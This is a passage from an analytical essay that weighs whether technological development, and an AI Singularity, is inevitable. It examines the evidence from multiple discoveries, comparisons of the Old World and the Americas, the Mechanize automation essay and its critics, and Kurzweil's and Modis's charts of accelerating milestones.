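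In *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, the historian Spencer Weart counted at least six independent discoveries of the formula. Most teams ignored it after finding it. Only the French team and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago combined it with experiments, in entirely different ways. Weart concluded that simultaneous discovery does not show that physics had to develop in one pattern. Kelly accepts that the differences mattered but still considers the abstract formula inevitable. Both can be right, but a fixed path depends on how people use a formula as well as on whether they find it.

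### Shared knowledge

The nuclear teams were also less isolated than they seem. Scientists had published the discovery of fission in early 1939, and according to *Scientists with a secret*, physicists took more than a year to make their self-censorship fairly complete. The teams therefore began with the same knowledge of physics, including the recent discovery of fission.

Most multiples have a shared background of this kind. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. INSEAD Knowledge traces the several discoveries of energy conservation to common influences, including a widespread interest in engines and a school of philosophy popular in German-speaking countries. Kelly notes that Konrad Zuse had built a programmable binary computer in Germany by 1941, and that people in Britain and the United States did not learn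 of it for decades. This is good evidence that the computer did not depend on one inventor or country, but engineers in all three countries had inherited the same mathematics and electrical technology.

Multiples therefore support the claim that once enough people with certain knowledge and tools work on a problem, somebody will probably solve it. They do not show that people were bound to acquire that knowledge and those tools. Kroeber, who was impressed by multiples, warned that they did not mean printing had been destined since the beginning of time to appear in Germany around 1450.

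A path made up of very likely steps can still be unlikely. If a path has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of completing all ten is only 35 percent. Second attempts and alternative routes would raise that figure, but we cannot tell from cases of independent invention alone how many alternatives there are.

When scientists lose contact, their work tends to diverge. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides of the First World War. The titles became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans hardly worked on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned from a colleague from the Soviet Union that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work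 on such problems. But these separations were short and incomplete, so they show that research topics can diverge but don't show that major technologies would.

### The Old World and the Americas

The Americas are a much better test. People had arrived from Asia by about 15,000 years ago, and rising seas later covered the land bridge they had used. The two hemispheres then had very little contact until 1492.

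People in both hemispheres began to farm within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, growing wheat and rice in the Old World and maize in the Americas. People in both also developed cities and writing. When Spanish soldiers entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1519, they easily recognised its markets, temples, causeways and aqueduct. Shared teaching or recent contact can't explain these similarities, so some developments do seem likely even in separate societies.

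Other technologies appeared only in the Old World. Craftspeople in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with working wheels, but nobody in the Americas is known to have used wheeled vehicles before Europeans came. Andean metalworkers made bronze, but there is no evidence that anyone in the Americas smelted iron. Kelly writes that people discovered steel independently on four continents, but by his count of the continents, those four would have to include the Americas. The Inca governed an empire of millions with knotted cords instead of writing, so writing was not a necessary stage in building a large state.

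Kelly's main evidence that inventions come in a set order is the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the innovations appeared in the three regions and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the Americas lowered it to 0.85.

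These correlations are high, but treating them as proof of a fixed path has several problems. Troeng chose innovations that had appeared in all three regions, which excludes any that appeared in only one. Only 22 of the 53 also arose independently in the Americas. Some of the order is unavoidable, since people cannot make an axe before they can make a blade. The first Americans also brought skills from Asia, so they may not have invented some of their early technology independently.

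Some of the rules Kelly draws from the record are also wrong. He says metalwork always follows pottery, even though it does not need to. But people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots.

Some of the gaps have good explanations. Carts are much less useful without large animals to pull them, and the llama is too small. Horses had once lived in the Americas but died out around the end of the ice age. This explains the lack of carts, but it also means the path depends on which animals happened to survive. Alternatively, people in the Americas may have needed more time, and might have smelted iron by now if Europeans had never come. We can't tell, because the conquest ended their independent development.

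The comparison also stops well before the technologies that matter most to the Singularity. No isolated society invented its own steam engine, transistor or computer. By the time people developed those, trade and printed books connected much of the world.

### The Industrial Revolution as six hard steps

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026), the economist Wim Naudé argues that the Industrial Revolution was very unlikely, which is nearly the opposite of a fixed path. Naudé borrows a model that the astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period. In this model, a *hard step* is a change that would normally take much longer than the time available. If an outcome requires k hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tᵏ. With six steps, doubling the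 time multiplies the chance by 64, so success usually comes late if it comes at all.

Naudé's six steps are a large population, a skilled population, a shift to smaller and better-educated families, institutions such as property rights, a culture that applies science to technology, and cheap energy. He thinks the last step was completed in about 1700. The Industrial Revolution came some 300,000 years into the history of our species, which he takes as a sign that it was hard to reach.

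Naudé assumes the number six rather than finding it in economic data. When he fits a power law to existing estimates of world output from year 1 to year 1700, he gets k = 0.6, or roughly one step. He then replaces those estimates with new ones based on a sixth power of time. This is circular, and it doesn't give the intended result because he adds the sixth-power term to a large starting value. Output in the new series grows only about 3.5-fold over 1,700 years, and his regression gives a k of about 0.2 when applied to the new figures. Carter's formula also doesn't apply to the size of the economy, because it describes the probability of an event.

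The steps do not fit the model well either. Carter's formula requires each one to be very unlikely in the time available, but Naudé does not estimate how long any of them should take. He takes the first three from the economist Oded Galor's theory of growth, in which they reinforce one another. A larger population produces more ideas, and faster technical change eventually leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. In that theory, the shift to smaller families results from growth rather than chance. The shift also came too late for Naudé's date, since birth rates in England began their lasting decline only in the 1870s.

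Industry may also have come late because conditions were unsuitable earlier. Naudé cites an objection to Carter by Mills and colleagues, who argue that humans appeared late because the Earth was not suitable for them earlier. Similarly, farming may have been impractical in the cold, unstable climate of the last ice age, which would explain why people in both hemispheres took it up fairly soon after the ice age ended. If so, we can learn little from most of the 300,000 years about how hard it was to industrialise.

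Naudé also treats the fact that the Industrial Revolution happened only once as a sign that it was improbable. But British machines and engineers reached Belgium, France and the United States within a few decades, and soon no society could industrialise without knowing that Britain had already done it. Because Britain's success ruled out later independent cases, a single Industrial Revolution is compatible with a probability of either 5 percent or 95 percent.

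## Technological determinism and the room for choice

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology follows its own course and that society adapts to it. People who hold this view may mean that people will eventually reach every capability that technology could provide, that they will reach them in a fixed order, that they will reach each one on a fixed date, or that a technology determines what kind of society uses it. Fixed dates would also fix the order, but otherwise each claim could be true without the others.

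### Every capability, eventually

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes the *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

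The technological completion conjecture covers only "important basic" capabilities. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits those words and refers to all possible capabilities, which would include every trivial gadget. The conjecture is also about what people will be able to do, and as Bostrom points out, they might obtain a capability and never use it.

He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued. That would require a permanent ban or lack of interest.

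If there is a 1 percent risk each year that somebody breaks a ban, the ban has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century but almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk were instead 50 percent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the ban would have a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. The conjecture therefore depends on whether a society can keep lowering the risk. General progress may raise it, because better instruments could eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort would succeed.

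The conjecture implies that if superhuman machine intelligence is possible, people will one day be able to build it, provided research continues. This helps the case for a Singularity in Vinge's sense. But the conjecture sets no deadline, so a wait of 10,000 years would not contradict it. Bostrom also allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time or not at all.

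### The order of inventions

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technologies develop in a fixed order. Karl Marx had written that the hand mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam mill one of industrial capitalists. Heilbroner concluded that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill, because technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society has to master steam before hydroelectric power, and electricity before nuclear power.

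As evidence that technologies develop in a particular order, he cited independent inventions, the absence of sudden leaps, and scientists' ability to predict roughly what technology will be able to do in 25 or 50 years. He admitted that this was not proof. His explanation for the order is more convincing. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-powered toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine required large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston that fit the cylinder. Other industries also had to supply parts and adapt their own products, which required specialised firms and a great deal of capital.

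These are good reasons to expect a fixed order wherever one technology depends on another, but independent technologies can come in any order. Suppose two independent lines of technology have five steps each, and the steps within each line must come in order. The ten steps could still come in 252 different orders. Societies that borrow technology can also skip steps, as many people in Africa did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

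Heilbroner considered technological determinism a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science drove technical change and societies had little means of controlling it. He thought technology was clearly a major historical force in Western society since 1700, so his argument does not support a fixed path of development starting from the stone axe. He also did not think anyone could predict when future discoveries would be made.

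### What machines do to societies

Heilbroner accepted only a "soft determinism" about technology's social results. Steam-powered factories needed workers to come to one place and keep the machines' hours, whereas craftsmen with hand tools could work at home. But the Soviet Union and the United States had similar machines and very different political systems. He was sure the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether it would bring capitalists or commissars.

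Marx's example may also have the politics backwards. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand mills in favor of central water mills, where they could collect dues more easily.

In an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (edited by Smith and Marx, 1994), the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three views that people call technological determinism. According to *nomological* determinism, the laws of nature and the current state of technology allow only one future, whatever people want. In the *normative* version, a society bases its decisions on efficiency and productivity and stops debating other goals. In the *unintended consequences* version, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw or can control.

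Bimber argued that only the nomological view deserves to be called technological determinism. A society that makes decisions based on efficiency could start using other criteria, and people's failure to foresee a result does not make it inevitable. This distinction is a useful test for any claim that technology left people no choice, because many such claims turn out to be about what people value or failed to predict.

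### The Mechanize essay

In October 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil published the essay that compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. They founded Mechanize, a company pursuing the automation they call inevitable, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. Luke Drago wrote the longest reply, *Technocalvinism* (2025). He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. These interests are a reason to check both sides' examples, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

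The table shows how the essay compares with the two earlier accounts.

| Claim | Bostrom | Heilbroner | Mechanize |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will reach every important capability | Yes, if research continues | Not discussed | Yes, if it offers a large, quick advantage |
| The order is fixed | Left open | Yes, for production technology | Roughly |
| The dates are fixed | Left open | No | No |
| The social results are fixed | Left open | Partly | Largely, since machines will replace human labour |

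The essay's first premise is that the "tech tree", meaning which technologies depend on which, is "discovered, not forged". Mechanize relies mainly on independent inventions and on similarities between Spain and the Aztec Empire. This evidence falls well short of showing that the path is fixed. Mechanize also argues that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Mechanize estimates that enough computing power to train a model like it first existed around 2020.

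Other inventions took far longer. A hot-air balloon needs little more than light fabric or paper and a fire, but nobody is known to have flown in one before 1783. Drago mentions an astronomical calculator that Greeks built in the second century BC. Nobody matched its complexity until at least the 14th century. He also returns to the absence of the wheel in Mesoamerica. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than 60 miles long, and people could have pushed wheelbarrows along them without draught animals.

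Drago concludes that either societies can choose which technologies to pursue or the best solution does not always get invented. Both possibilities conflict with the essay's statement that certain technologies "must emerge" at given stages. Wheels did eventually reach Mexico, as a determinist could point out, but the Spanish brought them, so their arrival shows only that useful technologies spread.

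### Whether incentives leave a choice

The essay's second premise is that people cannot refuse a technology that gives its users a big enough advantage. Mechanize accepts that governments have restricted nuclear power, but explains that people could burn coal or gas instead. It considers nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. It also says that smugglers got around Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and that US efforts to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

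The cases of machinery and encryption are good evidence that it is hard for one country to keep a technology from people elsewhere who want it, but they do not test an agreement among everyone able to develop the technology. Several countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but more than 80 years after the first one, only nine countries have any. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) points out that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia once wanted them too. A large military advantage was enough to get the weapons invented, but it did not force every capable country to acquire them.

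Drago has a good reply about substitutes. For a long time, solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised them anyway, and the growing market helped make them cheap. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on what people chose to develop earlier. (He overstates how far this has gone, since renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity, and he puts the share close to half.)

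He also accuses Mechanize of making its claim impossible to refute, because it can always say that a technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and that one they gave up offered too small an advantage. This objection would be fatal if the company judged the size of the advantage only afterwards, but it already predicts that countries that refuse AI will quickly fall far behind the rest.

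Borretti thinks frontier AI would be unusually easy to control because developing it costs hundreds of billions of dollars and depends on a small group of specialists. Governments would not have to look for individuals working alone on laptops. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, which leaves out Google, and Chinese companies are only some months behind. But even with these included, there would be far fewer companies to control than there are people who can write encryption software.

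Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raises a broader objection on LessWrong. Humanity is poorly coordinated today, but it could become better at acting on shared intentions, and a civilization that did so could steer its technological development. This is possible, but it might have major drawbacks. In a later paper, Bostrom considers a world in which some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless people changed how they govern themselves. He thinks that a general ability to make such a world safe would require far more preventive policing and global governance. Some people might prefer the risk of devastation to that much policing and governance.

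### From possible automation to full automation

Mechanize then argues that companies will replace workers completely instead of giving them better tools. In its example, a person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone present.

If a machine does 90 percent of a job instantly and a person must do the other 10 percent, each person can produce at most ten times as much as before. If the machine takes over the remaining 10 percent, that limit disappears. Employers would therefore have a strong incentive to automate the final part of the job.

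Drago replies that AI tools could stay competitive if enough people bought them. Workers threatened by automation would want tools that kept them employed, and their purchases would pay for improvements. Models that knew a person's values and private knowledge might also do some tasks better than a general model. He admits this is speculative. His argument also depended partly on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since then.

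The economic argument for automation is strong wherever customers care only about price and quality. It is weaker for jobs where customers want a human, such as professional chess, where players still have work even though computers have been stronger than all of them for years. Laws can also require a person to do a job, or at least to take responsibility for it. Mechanize would expect countries with such laws to fall behind, so its third premise depends heavily on its second.

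### When belief makes a race

The political theorists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suggest why these disputes are hard to settle. The paper predates the Mechanize essay and covers the wider argument over whether AI will transform society. In their view, the two sides disagree mostly about history and philosophy: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far anyone can extend a historical trend, and whether innovation will speed up or stall. Fisher and Severini do not think science can prove any of the answers.

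Fisher and Severini go a little too far, since researchers can test whether a machine does a particular job, and historians can check how long particular bans lasted. But nobody can run an experiment on the whole course of technology. Fisher and Severini also argue that some technologists avoid giving the universe a purpose only by treating "technology" as a single agent with a fate of its own.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. If powerful competitors expect someone to build an artificial general intelligence, each has a reason to build it first.

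Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 4. If both race, each gains 2. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other company holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two companies that trust each other to hold back will therefore do so, but if both consider a race inevitable, they will race.

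If racing alone is worth 5 instead, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the other company does. Trust no longer helps, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement. Borretti believes that the United States and China could cooperate because superintelligent AI would destroy the winner as well. Mechanize expects the winner to benefit enormously. They therefore disagree about whether anyone can stop the race largely because they disagree about what the winner would get.

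### Bicycles and keyboards

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied the bicycle, whose final form now looks obvious. Early high-wheeled bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn of the pedals, about 14 feet for a 54-inch wheel. Athletic young men liked the speed and the danger, but many women and older men considered the machine unsafe. Pinch and Bijker argued in 1984 that engineers could not simply look for the "best" bicycle, because these groups wanted different things.

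Lower bicycles used a chain, which let a 30-inch wheel turn 1.8 times for each turn of the pedals, covering the same 14 feet. In 1888 John Boyd Dunlop introduced an air-filled tyre to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. By the end of the 1890s, the low "safety bicycle" had almost completely replaced the high-wheeler. According to *Critical Constructivism*, an essay in the journal Logos, studies of cases like this freed the study of technology from the assumption that technology follows a single path set by science.

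The history of the bicycle is weaker evidence against determinism than it may seem. The safety bicycle eventually satisfied both racers and cautious riders, and people around the world have used the same basic design ever since. A determinist could say that the early disagreements affected only when this design was adopted. But rules helped to preserve it. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the one-hour distance record on a recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals while leaning back. The following year, cycling's governing body barred recumbents from its races and records. Nobody knows how common recumbents would be today if champions had ridden them.

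The QWERTY keyboard is a more famous example. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that an early lead had locked it in. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. David thought the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1936 was better, and cited US Navy tests in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

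Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, disputed this in 1990. They found that the Navy had measured its two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in the tests. In a 1956 US government study, QWERTY typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a group that had stayed with QWERTY.

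If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY is poor evidence that people get stuck with inferior technology. It is still good evidence that history can determine a design. When several layouts work about equally well, efficiency doesn't determine which one people adopt, which is why French and German keyboards could end up with different arrangements. People still use QWERTY on phones, which have none of a typewriter's moving parts. But none of this shows that people might have failed to invent the typewriter, so QWERTY is evidence about the details of technology and only weak evidence about its larger path.

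### Human cloning

Human cloning is a harder case for determinists, and Mechanize says it "appears to be a genuine counterexample". In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, there is no confirmed case of a cloned child.

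The bans are only part of the explanation. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, so early attempts to clone humans would have put mothers and children at great risk. The first monkeys cloned by the same method were not born until late 2017. Most people who want children also have other options. So for much of the period, researchers were holding back from something that they might not have been able to do safely and that few people wanted.

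Mechanize adds that a country would wait decades for any competitive advantage from cloning, so one generation of restraint proves little. This is fair. Cloning shows that governments and scientists can hold back a technology with small or distant benefits, but it is much weaker evidence that they could hold back one that promises large profits next year.

A related case shows how restraint can fail. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, despite a broad consensus among scientists that it was too early to try. One person was enough to show that it could be done, but it did not become normal practice. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and other scientists did not rush to follow him.

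### Whether inevitability removes blame

Miessler likes the idea of a single technology because it "takes the guilt and blame out of the conversation". Even if he is right that technologies such as television and Facebook had to appear, people may still be to blame for them.

People can be to blame for an outcome even if it was certain to happen. A trainee assassin who kills someone is guilty of murder, even if a supervisor was ready to shoot the victim had the trainee not done so. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used similar examples in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for an act they could not have avoided, if they did it for their own reasons. Some philosophers disagree and hold that nobody is to blame for anything if everything is determined. That view would excuse theft as much as building social media, so it gives no reason to treat technology differently from other human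 actions.

When a technology arrives also matters morally. Borretti says that building superintelligence now because someone will eventually build it is like dying today because everyone dies someday. If a technology does harm every year, someone who brings it forward by five years is responsible for five extra years of harm. Mechanize relies on the same reasoning when it argues that faster automation would bring medical cures sooner. If its founders take credit for that, they must also accept blame for any harm they hasten.

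Those costs may be large. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, guessed that there was a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level within 20 years. Mechanize expects people to live on investments, government support and charity instead. That may be true, but people who speed up the change need to defend it on those grounds rather than by saying that it was coming anyway.

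Inevitability would be an even weaker excuse for the details of a technology. Even if some company was bound to build a social network with hundreds of millions of users, Facebook did not have to rank posts as it did or collect the data it collected. Its managers made those decisions, and they could have made others without leaving the business.

Miessler's view is right in the narrower sense that it makes little sense to blame one inventor for a technology's existence if a dozen other people were about to invent it. The evidence on independent invention suggests that television would have arrived even if its inventors had been wiser, though its critics sometimes write as if it would not have. We can still blame people for hastening a harmful technology, designing it carelessly, or continuing to sell it once they knew what it did.

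## Charts of milestones that seem to speed up

Even if the path of technology were fixed, that alone would not show when the Singularity will come. Predicting a date requires premise 4, that change accelerates. The best-known chart of that acceleration is Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity".

Kurzweil's chart starts with the origin of life and continues through complex cells, mammals, stone tools, agriculture, writing and printing to the computer and the personal computer. An event's horizontal position shows how many years ago it happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so the step from a billion years to 100 million is as long as the step from 100 years to ten. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points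 lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence of continual acceleration from biology into technology.

### Doubling every decade

Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He measures progress in years at the rate of the year 2000. Earlier decades were slower, so the 20th century amounts to only about 20 such years. The world would make another 20 years of progress by 2014, and 20 more in the seven years after that. The 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, a thousand times as much as the 20th.

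The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate, the 20th century comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The 21st comes to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or about 20,000 years. If the rate rises continuously instead, the totals are about 14 and 14,800 years. The ratio is about a thousand in both cases.

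But the doubling claim conflicts with the Countdown chart. Kurzweil calls the gap between events the "paradigm-shift time", so if the rate doubled every decade, the gap should have halved every decade. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, about 70 years before the first general-purpose electronic computers. If that gap had halved every decade, it would have shrunk to less than a month a century later, when people began to buy personal computers, but the chart shows a gap of 14 years after the personal computer.

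One of Kurzweil's forecasts shows how the doubling claim can mislead. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within 50 years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene. He wrote in his 2005 book that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, but they were not. US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, but it works mainly by reducing appetite.

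### How memory can produce the straight line

A list of events can produce a straight line like Kurzweil's even if history did not speed up. Suppose people remember five important events from each tenfold span of age, such as five from between a million and 100,000 years ago and five from between 100 and ten years ago. If the events are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, each is 10^(1/5), or about 1.58, times as old as the next. Each event is therefore about 63 percent as old as the one before it, and the gap between them is about 37 percent of the older event's age.

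| Age of event | Gap to the next event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years | 370,000 years |
| 10,000 years | 3,700 years |
| 100 years | 37 years |

When the gap between one milestone and the next is always the same percentage of the milestone's age, the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Anyone who remembers fewer events the further back they look, so that the gaps grow in this proportion, will draw the same chart even if important events happened at a steady rate.

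Kurzweil lists fewer than five events per span, so the gap between one event and the next is a larger share of the earlier event's age. Life began about four billion years ago and complex cells came two billion years later, so the gap is half of life's age. The personal computer was about 29 years old when his book appeared, and the web came 14 years after the computer, so that gap is also about half.

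The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has both promoted this kind of pattern and doubted it. In the abstract of *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he describes intervals between notable events that seem to shrink to zero within a few decades, then asks whether this is only a by-product of how people allocate memory. In a later paper, *2006* (2007), he places writing 64 lifetimes before about 2040, printing 16 lifetimes before, and the dismantling of most of the most destructive weapons after the Cold War half a lifetime before. Historians 5,000 years from now seem unlikely to rank that last event with writing. Schmidhuber suggests that people may give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past, which would explain why there have always been prophets who think the end is near.

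Technology may still have accelerated. Toolmakers at Namorotukunan flaked stone in much the same way for 300,000 years, while technology has changed greatly in the past 300. The evidence for this comes from excavations and archives. The chart adds little, because its line would look the same whether technology accelerated or people just remember fewer of the older milestones.

### Extending the line to the present

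The journalist Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become intelligent, but he noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. The memory calculation gives a similar result, since 37 percent of a month is 11 days.

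Drum's exact figure means little, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. If he had extended the line to the previous day, the same calculation would have given a gap of nine hours. Kurzweil also had a reason to stop early, since nobody can plot an event until the next one has happened. Still, Drum was right that the missing years matter. The web was about 15 years old in 2005, and if the gap before the next milestone had also been half the web's age, that milestone would have appeared in the late 1990s.

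Kevin Kelly generalised the objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Because the chart measures age backward from the day someone draws it, he argued, the line always points to "now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any other chart-maker would do.)

We can check this with a list of milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled. The dates come from his *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), and the percentages show each gap as a share of the earlier event's age.

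| Gap | Length in years | Share of age, seen from 2000 | Share of age, seen from 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cities to writing | 6,093 | 55% | 56% |
| Writing to Greek democracy | 2,470 | 50% | 52% |
| Greek democracy to the fall of Rome | 997 | 41% | 45% |
| Fall of Rome to the Renaissance | 901 | 63% | 73% |
| Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution | 316 | 59% | 93% |

Even the change from 59 to 93 percent would move the last point by only about a fifth of a tenfold step, on a chart that covers eight or nine such steps. The chart from 1800 would therefore have looked nearly as straight as Kurzweil's, and Kelly is right.

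He also points out that an exponential curve on ordinary axes looks almost vertical wherever it ends. Philip Winston illustrated this by extending the same curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical became flat. This is correct too, but Kelly treats the two charts as if they showed the same kind of growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. On the Countdown chart, the rate doubles each time the number of years before the present halves, so a doubling took two billion years at the early end of the chart and five years when it began ten years ago.

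Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a trend can be extended only if the time axis is linear, the quantity is on a logarithmic scale, and there are good reasons to think the growth will not level off. He had already told Drum by email that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot go into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

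Kurzweil is right about the axes, but his answer means the "countdown" chart can't be extended to predict a Singularity, and fading memory could explain the past acceleration it shows. He offered another chart that does follow his rule, showing how long inventions took to reach mass use. The telephone took about 35 years to reach a quarter of Americans, and the web took about seven. Adoption was five times faster for an invention introduced 115 years later, so adoption times halved about every 50 years, not every ten.

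Kurzweil had a better reply to Kelly's point about exponential curves. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 20 million affected society as a whole, although both were doublings. Smooth growth can therefore cross an important threshold, but something other than the curve has to determine where that threshold is. For machine intelligence, Kurzweil sets it using his estimate that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

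### Pooling many people's lists

Kurzweil also anticipated the complaint that he had chosen events that fit his trend. He combined 15 lists of milestones, from sources including Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same slope with more scatter. Modis then grouped similar events from the lists into 28 "canonical milestones".

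Pooling the lists can cancel out one author's odd choices but not a bias that all the authors share. All of them were looking back from roughly the same period, and several specialised in human origins. The lists also overlapped. Two of Kurzweil's 15 are attributed to Modis, who says that only 12 were independent. One list had no dates, so Modis added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class.

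Modis's method of grouping events creates another problem. He sorted 302 events into time periods that were longer further back in time, then used the peaks in the number of events as his milestones. This grouping tends to space milestones evenly on a logarithmic scale, as memory also does. For example, the Renaissance, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method count as one milestone, though they were spread over centuries, while nuclear energy and the internet count as two, only 45 years apart.

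### Two curves and their forecasts

Modis used these milestones to argue against the Singularity. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. The change is then inversely proportional to the gap, so a milestone followed by another after 50 years brings twice as much change as one with a gap of 100 years. His measure of change therefore depends only on the spacing of the dates.

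He fitted two curves to these values. On the first, the change at each milestone grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.1 per milestone, and the time between milestones shrinks by the same factor. The shrinking gaps add up to a finite length of time, so the curve reaches infinite change in about 2022. On the second, total change follows an S-curve, so the change per milestone peaks in the 1990s and then falls.

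An S-curve can be written as

M / (1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

where M is the ceiling, x₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, it is almost identical to an exponential curve. When the S-curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 1 percent higher. At 10 percent of the ceiling it is 11 percent higher, and at the midpoint it is twice as high. This is Modis's best argument, because it means that a good exponential fit to early data is weak evidence that growth will continue.

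The two fits gave very different dates for the next milestones after the internet, which Modis dates to 1995.

| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast failed. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reported that none of the five expected milestones had appeared, and change did not become infinite in 2022. In 2012 he had written that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole 20th century. His list has at most three for that century, around 1900, 1950 and 1995, so the forecast required at least four events in 2025 on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet. AI improved quickly that year, but nothing like that happened. The 2012 claim also contradicts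 Modis's table, because the exponential curve would already have reached infinity in 2022.

This failure is not a direct refutation of Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in 2045. A rate that doubles every decade never becomes infinite.

The S-curve did not do well either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a new milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before the S-curve's forecast and 14 years after the exponential one. The result depends heavily on that date, which he chose as the time when people began to feel AI's effects. Dating the milestone to AlexNet in 2012 would put it only three years after the exponential forecast.

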